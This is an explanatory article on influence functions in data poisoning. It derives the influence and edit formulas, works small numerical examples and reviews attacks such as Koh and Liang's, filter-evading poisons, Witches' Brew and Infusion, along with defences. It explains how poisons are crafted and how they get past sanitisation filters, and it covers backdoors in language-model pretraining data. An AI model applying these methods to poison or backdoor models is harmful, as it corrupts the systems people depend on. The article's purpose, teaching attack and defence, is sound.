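# Influence estimates in data poisoning: crafting poisoned training data and tracing it

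## What is data poisoning, and what does an influence estimate measure?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some of the training examples so that a model trained on the data misbehaves as the attacker intended. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes poisoning from evasion attacks, in which the attacker feeds deceptive inputs to a trained model without tampering with its training.

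An influence estimate predicts how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more, had different content, or were missing. Retraining the model with that one change would show the effect directly, but doing this for each example in a large dataset takes too much compute, so an influence estimate calculates the effect without retraining. Such estimates belong to training-data attribution, the general name for methods that assign credit for a model's behaviour to individual training examples. An attacker can use influence estimates to choose which examples to add or edit, and a defender can use them to look for the examples that caused a model to misbehave.

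Getting bad data into a training set is often easy, because dataset builders collect from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes several routes. An outsider can put corrupted material on the web and wait for a crawler, or send it directly to a spam filter or chatbot that learns from its users. In federated learning, where many people's devices jointly train one model, a participant controls all the data on their own device. Language models learn first from pretraining data, a huge body of mostly scraped text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) recounts earlier work showing that an attacker could reach this data by buying expired web domains that published datasets still pointed to, or by editing Wikipedia. It also cites a 2025 finding that 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor,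 whatever the size of the model or the dataset. The paper criticizes some of the earlier work for not following the poisoned text through extraction and quality filtering before training, so it is less clear how much of that text would have survived.

### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker controls

Two of the three usual kinds of poisoning attack are untargeted and targeted. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of SpamBayes, an email filter: if the training messages marked as spam contain many words from ordinary mail, the filter starts to score ordinary mail as spam. A targeted attack changes the model's answer on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. Venomave, for instance, makes a speech recogniser misidentify one particular digit when one particular person says it.

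The remaining aim is a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), in the earliest case for deep networks the attacker digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training images so that the model would misread signs with stickers. Early attacks on language models used a meaningless string such as "cf" as the trigger. Later attacks used subtler triggers, such as the syntax of a sentence, which a search for odd strings would miss. A backdoor requires more of the attacker than a targeted attack usually does, because someone has to supply the trigger once the model is in use.

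Zhao and colleagues also sort attacks by what the attacker can change. Some attackers can change only labels, for example by marking pictures of cats as dogs. Others can change only the inputs. If an altered input's label still looks correct to a human, the example is called a clean-label poison, and reading through the dataset will probably not expose it. Other attackers can change both inputs and labels, or invent whole examples, as most backdoor attacks do. Fendley and colleagues add that hardly anyone has studied attacks that remove examples from the training data.

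They also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure. In data poisoning, the victim runs the training. Many papers assume the attacker knows how the victim does this, but the attacker may not. An attacker who doesn't know must do the calculations on a proxy model that the attacker can inspect and hopes is similar to the victim's.

Goldblum and colleagues write the attacker's task as two nested optimisation problems. The outer problem is to choose poisoned examples, using only changes the attacker can make without being caught, so that the trained model gives the answer the attacker wants. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that best fit the clean and poisoned examples together. The naive approach requires a full training run for every candidate set of poisons. Influence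 functions reduce this computation by approximating how the trained parameters shift when the data changes a little.

### The influence function

Suppose a model has parameters θ, and training chooses them to minimise the average loss over *n* examples, the loss being a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε and minimise again. The best parameters shift slightly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use a classic result for the rate of that shift:

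dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which lists how fast that loss would rise if each parameter went up. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes curvature, which is how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters move. Moving the parameters in a direction of high curvature worsens the model's fit to the rest of the training data much more than moving them equally far in a direction of low curvature.

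At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Giving z extra weight ε adds ε∇L(z) to the gradient, and moving the parameters by Δ changes it by about HΔ. At the new minimum these two changes cancel, so HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0 and Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z). Dividing by ε gives the rate in the formula.

A list of parameter changes tells a person very little, so the usual practice is to pick a measurement: a single number f that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on one test input or the probability of one answer. Multiplying the parameter change by the gradient of the measurement gives the influence score of z:

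score(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applies this form to language models. Deleting an example from the dataset amounts to giving it a weight of −1/n, so the predicted change in the measurement is the score times −1/n. The attacker's editing formula comes from treating a replacement as a deletion plus an addition.

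An influence estimate needs the Hessian because a training example's similarity to the test input doesn't reliably show whether it helps or hurts. Koh and Liang compared estimates with and without the Hessian on a model that classifies handwritten digits as 1s or 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. In fact, many of the harmful images were 7s drawn so differently that they made the model less sure of the test image. Influence also depends on the loss gradient, which is large for examples the model fits badly, so outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have large influence. This helps defenders find wrong labels, but it also makes ambiguous training images good targets for attackers.

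The sign of an influence score is easy to misread because it depends on both the measurement and the paper's convention. In the convention above, a positive score means that more weight on the example raises the measurement. Such an example is harmful if f is the loss on a test input, as in Koh and Liang's paper, but helpful if f is the probability of the right answer. Other papers reverse the sign in the formula itself. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) omits the leading minus from the influence function, so an example that pushes the output up gets a negative score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines the score as minus the derivative of the test loss, so a positive score means that deleting the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Someone who misreads the sign will delete the best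 examples and keep the poisons, so it is worth checking on a case small enough to work by hand.

### A worked example

Suppose we fit a model with one parameter θ to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimising the average squared distance (x − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4. How far would θ move if we removed the 10?

- The gradient of the loss on 10, at θ = 4, is −2 × (10 − 4) = −12. It is negative because raising θ would reduce the loss on that example.
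- The second derivative of the squared distance is 2 for every example, so the Hessian is 2.
- The parameter change per unit of extra weight is −(1/2) × (−12) = 6. More weight on the 10 pulls the mean up, as it should.
- Deletion is a weight of −1/5, so the predicted move is 6 × (−1/5) = −1.2.

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5. The formula gives the right direction but understates the size by a fifth.

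The gap comes from the Hessian, because deleting the 10 removes both its pull on θ and its share of the curvature. On the same scale, the four remaining examples supply a curvature of 1.6, but the formula still uses 2. The lost pull is 12/5 = 2.4, and dividing it by 1.6 gives the correct 1.5. Koh and Liang's derivation drops the term for this change in curvature, which is legitimate when ε is tiny, but one fifth is too large. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, the same error would be about one part in 50,000. For logistic regression, Park and colleagues use the one-step Newton approximation, which restores the term by dividing by one minus the example's share of the curvature. Here that gives −1.2 / 0.8 = −1.5, which is exact.

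The measurement f adds its own approximation error. Let f be the squared error on a new data point, 2. At θ = 4, the squared error is 4 and its gradient is 4, so the score of the 10 is 4 × 6 = 24 and the predicted effect of deleting it is −24/5 = −4.8. But the squared error can't fall by more than 4, and it actually falls by 3.75, to 0.25. The estimate treats the squared error as a straight line when it is a curve, so it becomes less accurate the further the parameters move. This may not matter for ranking examples, because only the order has to be right.

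The five numbers also show that the effects of deleting examples separately may not add up to the effect of deleting them together. Deleting only the 4 leaves the mean unchanged, and deleting only the 10 moves it by −1.5. Deleting both moves it by −2, because each remaining example counts for more when fewer are left. Park and colleagues observe that the vast majority of attribution methods assume additivity, meaning that the effect of a set is the sum of the effects of its members. Attackers and defenders both rely on this assumption, because poisons normally come in sets. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that removing a group can move the parameters a long way, and proposes a correction that accounts for curvature within the group's effect.

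### From five numbers to a neural network

The derivation fails for neural networks in two places. First, it assumes that there is a single minimum and that training has reached it. A large network has many equally good parameter settings, and engineers usually stop training before it settles, so the curvature may be zero or negative in some directions, in which case H has no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues follow earlier work in replacing H with an approximation, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature, plus a small constant λ (damping) that keeps the inverse stable.

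With this repair, the estimate now describes a local adjustment, in which the current model is changed to fit z slightly better while its parameters and its outputs on the training data stay close to where they were. It does not describe what a fresh training run without z would have produced. Grosse and colleagues say that they test their estimates against the local adjustment and leave aside how well it matches real training. The mismatch is one possible reason when the estimates fail, as they did in most of the tests in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024).

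The Hessian's size is also a problem. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it would have 10¹⁸ entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) is an approximation that makes the calculation feasible. It ignores curvature between layers, and within each layer it builds the curvature from two small tables, one describing the signals that enter the layer and one describing the gradients at its output. In the basic version, without the eigenvalue correction, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs about two million stored entries instead of the full block's trillion (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The eigenvalue correction then refits how strong the curvature is along each of the directions that the two tables define. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence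 in language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

Choosing the right order of multiplication also saves a lot of computation. One can compute ∇f · H⁻¹ once for a given measurement, and then each training example requires only its own gradient and one multiplication. This makes it realistic for a defender to consider searching millions of suspect examples for the source of one bad output, though computing millions of gradients still takes a lot of work.

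Several other estimators come up repeatedly in work on poisoning:

- TRAK, from Park and colleagues, treats the trained network as if it were a linear model, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages the resulting scores over a handful of trained models.
- TracIn does without the Hessian. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follow how the loss on a test input changed whenever training used a given example. In practice they take saved checkpoints of the training run, multiply the two gradients at each one, and add up the products, scaled by the learning rate. A positive score means that the example reduced the test loss. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the methods it covers before TracIn define influence through changes to the training set. TracIn instead divides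 up the credit for what happened in one actual run.
- *DataInf* (2023) offers a fast influence calculation suited to LoRA, a cheap way of fine-tuning a large model in which only some small added matrices change.
- Datamodels are the expensive route. One trains a great many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its subset. Each coefficient is the influence of one example. *Datamodels* (2022) reports a near-perfect match between these predictions and the outputs of image classifiers trained on new subsets.
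- Similarity of internal representations needs no gradients at all. It ranks training examples by how close the network's internal activations on them are to its activations on the test input. Park and colleagues class it as a heuristic: the matches often look convincing, but in their tests they gave no meaningful prediction of what retraining would do.

### How to score an attack, and a search for poisons

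The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of targeted or triggered test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. A clean model may sometimes give the attacker's answer by accident, so a fair report compares the poisoned model's rate with the clean model's. Fendley and colleagues also list clean performance and efficiency. Clean performance is how well the poisoned model still does on normal inputs, which matters because an obviously worse model will attract attention. Efficiency is how much the attack achieves for the amount of data poisoned. Influence estimates matter mostly for efficiency, since they are supposed to help the attacker find where a small change has the most effect.

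Precision and recall are the two basic measures of a defender's search. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. Recall, which some papers call the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned examples that get flagged. Suppose 10,000 training examples include 100 poisons, and a method flags 200 examples, 80 of them poisoned. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. Whether that is a good result depends on what the defender does with the flagged examples. If the defender can discard all 200, losing the 120 clean ones matters little, and the result depends on whether the 20 remaining poisons are enough for the attack to succeed.

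Precision is hard to achieve when poisons are rare. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defence for models that summarise text, ranks the training pairs by the absolute size of their influence and keeps the top 20% as suspects. If 1% of the data were poisoned, the precision of a shortlist that long could be at most 5%, even if it contained every poison. The defence therefore passes the shortlist through a further filter based on meaning.

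### One formula, two searches

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd observations can distort a result. Grosse and colleagues credit Hampel's 1974 work, while Koh and Liang cite Cook's 1977 work and a related 1972 idea of Jaeckel's. The datasets were tiny by present standards, and one 1980 paper used 24 observations. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues poisoned a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier. In 2017, Koh and Liang applied influence functions to deep learning and proposed using them both to poison training data and to find corrupted examples in it. They recognised the 2012 attack's calculation as mathematically equivalent to their own, though Biggio and colleagues had derived it without mentioning influence. Koh and Liang altered training photographs too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier would misclassify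 chosen test photographs. They also flipped the labels on a tenth of the emails in a collection and used influence to decide which emails a human should check first.

Attackers and defenders use the same score, −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z), but choose f and z differently. An attacker sets f to the probability of the answer they want, then searches the examples they could write or edit for a z that would raise it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes Infusion, a recent attack of this kind by Rosser and colleagues that uses influence functions both to select existing training examples and to perturb them. A defender sets f to the probability of the bad answer the model gave and scores each example z already in the training set to look for those that made the answer more likely.

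The defender has the real model and data, while the attacker may have only a proxy for the model. But the attacker knows f from the start. A defender who has not yet seen anything go wrong has no bad answer to measure and must measure something else. Koh and Liang's email check used each example's influence on its own loss. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* averages the influence over 1,000 validation documents that the defender trusts to be clean.

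## How does an influence estimate become a poisoned example?

An influence score estimates how a training example in its current form affects the model. An attacker who can edit the example also needs to know which edits would change the model as intended. Koh and Liang derived a formula for this from the influence function. An attacker can use it to improve a poisoned example in small steps, much as training improves a model. Most of the attacks below use this formula or a simplified version of it.

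### The two-level problem

Let D be the clean training data, P the poisons, and θ*(P) the parameters that come out of training on both. In these symbols, the attacker's two nested problems become:

maximise f(θ*(P)) over the allowed P, where θ*(P) minimises the average loss on D and P together.

Here f is the attacker's measurement, and "allowed" usually means that the poisons are few and look normal. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The attacker moves first by releasing the poisons, and the defender responds by training on them. The attacker has to anticipate that response, because the poisons affect f only through the parameters that training produces.

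If the attacker knew how f changes with each number in P, they could improve the poisons by small uphill steps. By the chain rule,

df/dP = ∇f · dθ*/dP

The first factor takes little compute. Most of the compute goes into the second, which is the rate at which the outcome of a whole training run changes with the data.

Finding that rate by trial and error is impractical even for small models. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks on a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails, each recorded as 5,116 word counts. An attacker who adds 3% poisons has to write 124 emails, which means choosing about 634,000 numbers. Testing a small change to each number by retraining would take about 634,000 training runs and would give only the direction of a single step.

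An attacker could instead differentiate through the training run itself, which gives derivatives known as metagradients. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) call this intractable for deep networks in *Witches' Brew*, though attackers have since found ways to use metagradients. MetaPoison, an earlier attack on image classifiers, differentiated through only a couple of training steps at a time, but by Geiping and colleagues' count it still required up to 8,893 passes through the training data.

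### The edit formula

Influence functions avoid this cost. Suppose the attacker changes the input x of one training example z to x + δ and leaves its label alone. Call the edited example z′. The edit amounts to taking weight away from z and giving the same weight to z′, so the reasoning behind the influence function carries over:

- Moving weight ε from z to z′ changes the gradient of the average loss by ε(∇L(z′) − ∇L(z)).
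- As before, the parameters shift until they cancel this change, so Δ = −εH⁻¹(∇L(z′) − ∇L(z)).
- Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so a complete replacement means ε = 1/n.
- If δ is small, the difference between the two gradients is about ∇ₓ∇L(z) δ. The table ∇ₓ∇L(z) is the mixed derivative of the loss. It lists how the example's pull on each parameter changes as each number in the input changes.

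Putting these together gives the edit formula:

Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z) δ

Multiplying by the gradient of the measurement gives the effect the attacker cares about:

Δf ≈ −(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z) δ

Only the last step of the derivation needs a small δ. Koh and Liang point out that the form with two separate gradients also covers discrete changes, such as swapping a word or flipping a label.

The five numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, whose mean is 4, make a good check. What happens if someone changes the 10 to 15? The loss on x is (x − θ)² and its gradient is −2(x − θ). Raising x by one lowers that gradient by 2, so the mixed derivative is −2. The Hessian is 2, n is 5 and δ is 5, which gives

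Δθ = −(1/5) × (1/2) × (−2) × 5 = 1

The new mean is 25/5 = 5, so the formula is exactly right. Editing the 10, unlike deleting it, doesn't change the curvature, because the second derivative of a squared distance is 2 for any value of x.

For most models, the formula is only approximate. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to the points (1, 1) and (1, 3), again by least squares. The best slope is 2. If we move the second point to (2, 3), the formula predicts that the slope will fall by 0.5, but it falls by 0.6. Moving the point further from the origin changes its pull on the slope and also increases the curvature of the loss, and the formula ignores the change in curvature.

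The measurement adds its own error, as it did for deletion. If f is the squared error on a new data point, 2, the formula gives an increase in f of 4 when the 10 changes to 15, but f actually rises by 5, from 4 to 9. An attacker can tolerate errors of this size because they mainly need the right direction.

### From the formula to a poisoned photograph

In the formula for Δf, the terms in front of δ combine into one number per pixel (or per word count), the rate at which f rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises f. If the result is no longer an allowed poison, the attacker replaces it with the nearest allowed one, which is called projection. The formula applies only near the current model, so the attacker then retrains on the edited data and repeats the calculation. Each step takes one training run, however many pixels there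 are.

The factor 1/n does not change the direction, and Koh and colleagues leave it out of their version, but it limits how much one edit can achieve. In a dataset of 50,000 numbers, raising one by 5 moves the mean by only 0.0001. An attacker who can edit only a few examples therefore needs the other factors to be large, above all H⁻¹.

Koh and Liang tried the method on a classifier that told dogs from fish. They took Inception v3, a large image network that had already learned from other photographs, and froze all of it except the top layer. They then trained that layer on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. The classifier got 591 of 600 test photographs right. For each of the 591, they searched for an invisible edit to the training photographs that would flip the answer:

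| Training photographs edited, out of 1,800 | Share of the 591 answers flipped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | all but one photograph |

Each test photograph had its own poisoned training set, so these are 591 separate attacks. In another experiment, editing one training photograph flipped the predictions for several test photographs at once.

Koh and Liang allowed only changes small enough to disappear when the pixels are rounded to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. Such changes are invisible, but saving the poisoned photograph in an ordinary format would erase them, so this version of the attack works only if the victim accepts unrounded pixel values.

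Such a small change can matter partly because the frozen network magnified it. At the top layer, the edited photograph was about as far from the original as a typical training photograph is from the centre of its class. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the effect. The top layer receives 2,048 numbers per photograph, more than there are training photographs, so the training data hardly vary in some directions. In those directions the curvature is low and H⁻¹ is large, which means that few other examples counteract a push. Koh and Liang found that their attack pushed the photographs in these directions, and they expected it to become harder as the training set grew.

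Freezing all but the top layer also met the influence function's assumption that the loss is convex. The classifier left to train is a logistic regression, whose loss curves upwards everywhere, so training can't get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. Retraining after every step also took little compute. The result is therefore good evidence about small classifiers trained on top of someone else's network, which is common practice, but much weaker evidence about networks that learn all their layers from the poisoned data.

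### Getting past a filter

Koh and Liang's victim did not inspect the training data. A more careful victim would filter out anything odd before training, and any poison removed this way would have no effect. Koh and colleagues therefore had the attacker account for the filter when crafting the poison. They also aimed to raise the error rate on the whole test set rather than flip a single prediction.

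Each of the five filters removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. One measured an example's distance from the centre of its class, and another measured that distance only along the line between the two class centres. The other three flagged examples that the model fitted badly, that lay far from their nearest neighbours, or that did not match the main patterns of variation in the data.

The two filters based on class centres are hard to evade because 3% of the data can't move a centre very far, so the attacker has to craft poison that passes them. After each gradient step, the attack moves the poison to the nearest point that passes both filters. This is the same projection as before, with a different set of allowed poisons.

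The attack gets past the other three by repetition. A poison with several near-copies beside it no longer looks isolated, and the model is more likely to fit it. Bunching the poisons together weakens the attack only slightly. Koh and colleagues proved that for logistic regression and for a support vector machine with two classes, two distinct poisons, one per class and repeated as often as necessary, can do anything that a more varied set of the same size can do. The proof assumes that the filter's rules stay fixed and that the points the filter accepts in each class form a convex region.

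They ran the influence-based attack against a linear support vector machine on three datasets, counting only the damage that survived whichever filter worked best:

| Dataset | Test error, clean | With 1% poisons | With 3% poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam or ordinary email) | 3% | 13% | 21% |
| Dogfish (features from the dog and fish photographs) | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 0.7% | little change | little change |

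A figure caption in the same paper gives the highest Enron error as 23%. Earlier work had proved that the two filters based on class centres protect the digit data against small amounts of poison. The email data are more vulnerable, perhaps because they have more word-count features than emails. A simpler influence attack, without the bunched poisons and some other refinements, never raised the Enron error above 10%.

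These attackers had the advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test set and the victim's training procedure. The filters were also purely statistical, and a person might well have noticed an "email" whose word counts matched no possible sentence. Stronger regularisation penalises large parameters, which limits what any single example can do, but Koh and colleagues found that it can make poisoning more damaging. A heavily regularised model can't fit the poisoned examples, and examples that a support vector machine hasn't fit continue to affect its parameters.

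The influence function was also the slowest of the three tools they tried. In another of their attacks, the attacker first chooses bad parameters for the victim to learn, then looks for poisons whose gradients cancel the gradient of the clean data at those parameters, so that training will settle there. This needs no inverse Hessian. On Enron it reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while the influence attack took 286 minutes to reach the same error, even with a graphics processor. The faster attack could also handle IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews that was too large for the influence attack, and raised the error from 12% to about 28%. So even on simple models, where the influence function is most accurate, it was not the best way to build this kind of poison.

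### Recommenders and medical records

The same calculation works on data other than photographs and emails. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) applied it to recommender systems, where the poisoned examples are fake users whose invented ratings get a chosen product recommended to real people.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses influence estimates to attack off-policy evaluation, which uses records made while people followed one decision rule to estimate how well a different rule would perform. A hospital might use it to judge a new treatment plan from old patient records, without trying the plan on anyone. The attacker's f is the plan's estimated value, and the attacker wants to get a bad plan approved or a good one rejected.

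The records affect this estimate both by shaping the fitted model and by entering the final calculation directly, so a record's influence has two terms. Only the term that runs through the model contains the inverse Hessian. Lobo and colleagues then assume that the influences of different records add up. Under that assumption, the attacker's best plan is to pick the records with the largest influence and push each as far as the limit allows in the direction its influence gives.

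The attack was tested on five evaluation methods in simulated problems. In a simulation of HIV treatment, it changed the estimate from one method, Bellman residual minimisation, by more than 340%. The estimate from weighted importance sampling barely changed on the same data, but it was off by 100% in a simulation of a car that has to climb a hill. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the changes clearly mattered. Choosing the records by influence mattered less. On the HIV and cancer simulations, randomly chosen records worked about as well once the attacker changed them in the right direction. It is less clear how much of the data the attacker needs to corrupt. The paper's introduction gives 3% to 5% of the observed states, but the caption of the table with the matching errors gives the corrupted share as 1.0.

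These value models were linear, and the models of how people had chosen their actions were logistic regressions. Lobo and colleagues chose linear functions partly because influence functions for more complicated models would have taken too long to compute.

### What happens without the inverse Hessian

Lu and colleagues observe that the existing attacks on overall accuracy worked best on convex models. Some were formulated assuming convexity, and others generated poisoned examples one at a time, which is too slow for a deep network. The inverse Hessian is a large part of both problems, which is a reason to leave it out.

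In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tested the edit formula in an attack meant to make a model fail on one kind of input, such as faces of people of a certain age and ethnicity, and work normally on everything else. The attacker never sees the victim's training data, but has similar data and can train a proxy model of the same design. The simplest version of the attack gives wrong labels to examples from the chosen group. Jagielski and colleagues then tried to improve those examples by editing the pixels, once with the full formula and once with H replaced by the identity, which assumes equal curvature in every direction.

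The victim was a network that guessed gender from photographs of faces. The table gives the average rise in error on new photographs from ten chosen groups, when the attacker added as many poisons as the group had members in the training data:

| Attack | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels only | 8.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Wrong labels, pixels edited without the inverse Hessian | 15.5 points | 18.2 points |
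| Wrong labels, pixels edited with the inverse Hessian | 38.6 points | too slow to finish |

With the lower layers frozen, including the inverse Hessian more than doubled the damage, but each attack took about 5.4 hours instead of 40 seconds. Jagielski and colleagues write in their introduction that the version without the inverse Hessian performs better than the influence attack, but in these results it is only faster. With all layers in training, that version did worse than simply using wrong labels. Nobody knows how the full formula would have done, because the team did not run it after estimating that each attack would take more than a day.

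Wrong labels alone can be enough when the attacker is free to use them. In the same paper, wrong labels raised the error on the five worst-hit groups of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by an average of 62 percentage points in a fully trained network. Careful editing matters most when the poisons must keep their correct labels.

### Witches' Brew

In Witches' Brew, Geiping and colleagues attacked networks trained from scratch on the poisoned data, and they kept every label correct. The attacker wants the network to give one particular test photograph, the target, a chosen wrong label. If the attacker could add the target to the training set with that label, its gradient would push the network towards the mistake at every training step. Witches' Brew edits other training photographs so that their combined gradient points in the same direction.

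To see why this works, let f be the loss on the target with the wrong label, which the attacker wants to lower. A training step with step size α and training gradient g moves the parameters by −αg, which changes f by about −α ∇f · g. When ∇f and g point in broadly the same direction, ∇f · g is positive, so the victim's own training lowers f. The argument does not assume that the model is at a minimum or require an inverse Hessian.

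Witches' Brew takes a network already trained on clean data and holds its parameters fixed. It then edits the poisons to maximise the cosine similarity between their combined gradient and ∇f. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the gradients' directions agree, regardless of their lengths. This objective is closely related to the influence score, −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z). If H is replaced with the identity, the score becomes −∇f · ∇L(z), the negative dot product of the same two gradients that Witches' Brew aligns.

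Without curvature, the attacker has no estimate of how far the model will move or how strongly the other training examples will counteract the poison. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss keeps falling if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, but the attack aligns them at only one setting of the parameters, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the loss will keep falling. In practice, they found that the training gradient in a poisoned network stayed aligned with the target's on average throughout training, while in a clean network the two pointed in opposing directions for most of training.

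What the attacker gains is mostly speed. Each step involves only the poisons, so the attacker doesn't need the rest of the training data, and a single public network can serve as the proxy model. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, in under four hours on one graphics processor. They estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days. (Infusion goes back to influence functions.)

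On CIFAR-10, the attack edited 1% of the training photographs and changed no colour value by more than 16 of its 256 levels. The target got the attacker's label in 90% of newly trained networks, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Two older attacks, which try to make the poisons resemble the target inside the network, succeeded less than 4% of the time. Those attacks had worked when the network's lower layers were nearly fixed, so success in that setting was a poor guide to success on a network trained from scratch. On ImageNet, editing 0.05% of the photographs by at most 8 levels worked 80% of the time. These averages come from small samples of ten targets per experiment and eight networks per target.

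Koh and Liang needed between one and ten photographs to flip an answer, with changes so small that rounding would erase them. Witches' Brew used about 500 photographs on CIFAR-10 and much larger changes. The difference is roughly how much more the attacker had to alter without the frozen layers.

The success rate also depends on details of the victim's training. Most people who train image networks randomly shift, crop and flip the photographs during training. When the victim did this and the attacker had not planned for it, success fell from 100% to 32.5%. It recovered to 91% when the attacker applied the same kinds of random changes while making the poisons. On a harder benchmark, with 100 targets and a limit of 8 levels, the attack succeeded 45% of the time when the victim's network had the same design as the proxy, and 8% of the time when it had a rather different design, VGG11. Preparing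 the poisons on several designs together, including VGG11, raised that 8% to 35%.

Hitting many targets with one set of poisons is even harder. When Jagielski and colleagues used Witches' Brew to target 30 photographs at a time, it flipped the classification of 7% of them if they were random members of one class and 13% if they resembled one another.

Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing the model's design. They tried one target and allowed changes of up to 32 levels. The model ranked the attacker's label among its five best guesses in all five runs, and first in one.

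## Does influence-guided editing work on neural networks and language models?

Witches' Brew worked on deep networks by leaving out curvature. EK-FAC makes curvature practical to estimate, and in *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used it to restore the full edit formula. They tried the attack on small image classifiers, on a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that encrypts strings of letters, and on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the image classifiers, the attack always raised the probability of the answer the attacker wanted, but made it the top answer in under a third of cases. It had only a slight effect on the language model.

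The third version of the paper, from March 2026, adds comparisons with related methods and keeps the image results of an earlier version.

### How Infusion works

Rosser and colleagues assume that the attacker has a proxy model they can inspect fully and a representative sample of the kind of data the victim uses. The attacker can edit 100 to 200 documents already in the training data, which Rosser and colleagues put at 0.02% to 0.2% of the total. The attacker can't control the order of the documents in training, or any later stage such as fine-tuning. Most poisoning attacks on language models insert text that openly demonstrates the unwanted behaviour, and Infusion is meant to work without such text.

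The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a measurement. To make a classifier call a particular photograph of a car a ship, for example, they use the log-probability of "ship" on that photograph.
2. They compute an influence score for every training example with EK-FAC and select the 100 with the most negative scores.
3. They edit those 100 examples in the direction that the edit formula gives.
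4. They put the edited examples back in place of the originals, and the model trains on the result.

Rosser and colleagues say they selected the examples whose removal would help the attacker most. Their printed formula implies the opposite, because it gives a negative score to an example that already helps the attacker. The scores they ranked presumably had the reverse sign.

For a deep network, the mixed derivative in the edit formula would be an enormous table, so Rosser and colleagues never build it. They use EK-FAC to compute v = H⁻¹∇f, then multiply v by the training example's loss gradient to get a single number. Standard training software can directly calculate how that number changes with each pixel. Infusion computes all the editing steps (50 for each photograph) from one snapshot of the model, whereas Koh and Liang retrained the model after every step.

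Rosser and colleagues tested the edits over a short stretch of training. They went back to a checkpoint from late in the clean model's training, swapped in the edited examples and continued from there. For the image classifiers, this meant repeating only the last of ten passes through the data.

### Results on photographs

The main experiment used a very small image network and 45,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. The attack edited 100 of them, or 0.2%. Rosser and colleagues took 200 test photographs and tried to push the model's prediction for each one towards each of the ten classes, in 2,000 runs. The probability of the target class rose in every run, by 23 percentage points on average. The share of runs in which the target class was the model's top prediction rose from 10% to 37%.

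The starting figure is 10% because each photograph was paired with all ten classes, so the model's original answer always matched one of the ten targets. In 200 of the runs, the model therefore gave the target answer before the attack. The attack succeeded in 547 of the other 1,800 runs, or 30%. Rosser and colleagues also report "100% success", but for that figure they count any rise in the target's probability as a success.

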